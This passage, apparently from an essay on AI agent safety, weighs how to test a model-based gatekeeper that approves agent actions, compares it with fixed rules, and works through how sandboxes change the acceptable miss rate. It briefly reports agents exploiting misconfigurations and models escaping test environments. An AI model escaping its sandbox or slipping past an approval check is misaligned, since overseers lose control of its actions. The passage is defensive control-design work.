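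Larch's false-block limit rules out the easiest way to game a miss rate, which is to block nearly everything. Real incidents provide another check. At a miss rate below 1%, 100 severe actions a year should lead to fewer than one miss on average. If Larch's users report six misses in a year, the test cases were probably too easy, or many more than 100 severe actions reached the gatekeeper.

### Whether fixed rules should decide instead

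Hall, in *Don't use an LLM to decide what your AI agent is allowed*, argues that no language model should make the final decision. An agent needs a guard because clever text can mislead it, and a second model has the same weakness. A model may also allow an action one day and block it the next, without a reason that an auditor could examine. A fixed rule, such as one against deleting the production database, gives the same result every time. Hall would let a model flag suspicious actions but leave the decision to fixed rules, and he is building a tool that works this way. OWASP's advice to enforce authorization in the target system is consistent with his approach.

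He is right about actions that nobody should take, whatever the user has said. If Larch never has a reason to delete the production database, a fixed rule takes less compute and is more reliable than any model, and the gatekeeper's test can leave that action out.

A fixed rule can be consistent and still be wrong. If it allows every command beginning with `git push`, it will approve the deletion of a shared branch every time. Blocking all remote deletions would also block the ones that users ask for. Whether "clean up old branches" permits a particular deletion depends on the conversation, and nobody can write rules in advance for every conversation. Without a model, the tool has to send such cases to a person, and most of the people in Anthropic's study approved dangerous commands.

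Fixed limits can still make the gatekeeper's job less demanding. Suppose a company expects 200 dangerous actions a year to reach its gatekeeper and can bear $20,000 a year in damage. The highest miss rate it can accept is

tolerable damage / (dangerous actions × average harm per miss).

A sandbox leaves the gatekeeper's ability unchanged but reduces the harm per miss:

| Situation | Average harm per miss | Highest acceptable miss rate | Cases needed, with no misses |
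|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | $10,000 | 1% | 299 |
| Sandbox that always holds | $500 | 20% | 14 |
| Sandbox that fails for one miss in 20 | $975 | 10.3% | 28 |

If the sandbox always held, a much weaker gatekeeper would be good enough, and the company could show this with far fewer cases. The last row is more realistic, because NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and Johnson reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. A company that lowers its minimum because of a sandbox therefore has to test the sandbox too, and consider the worst single loss, which the average can hide.

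The calculation applies only to limits that remain in force after the gatekeeper approves an action. In Codex, a wrong approval lets the command run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox can't limit the harm. To justify a weaker gatekeeper, a company needs limits that no approval can lift, such as keeping production passwords off the machine where the agent runs.
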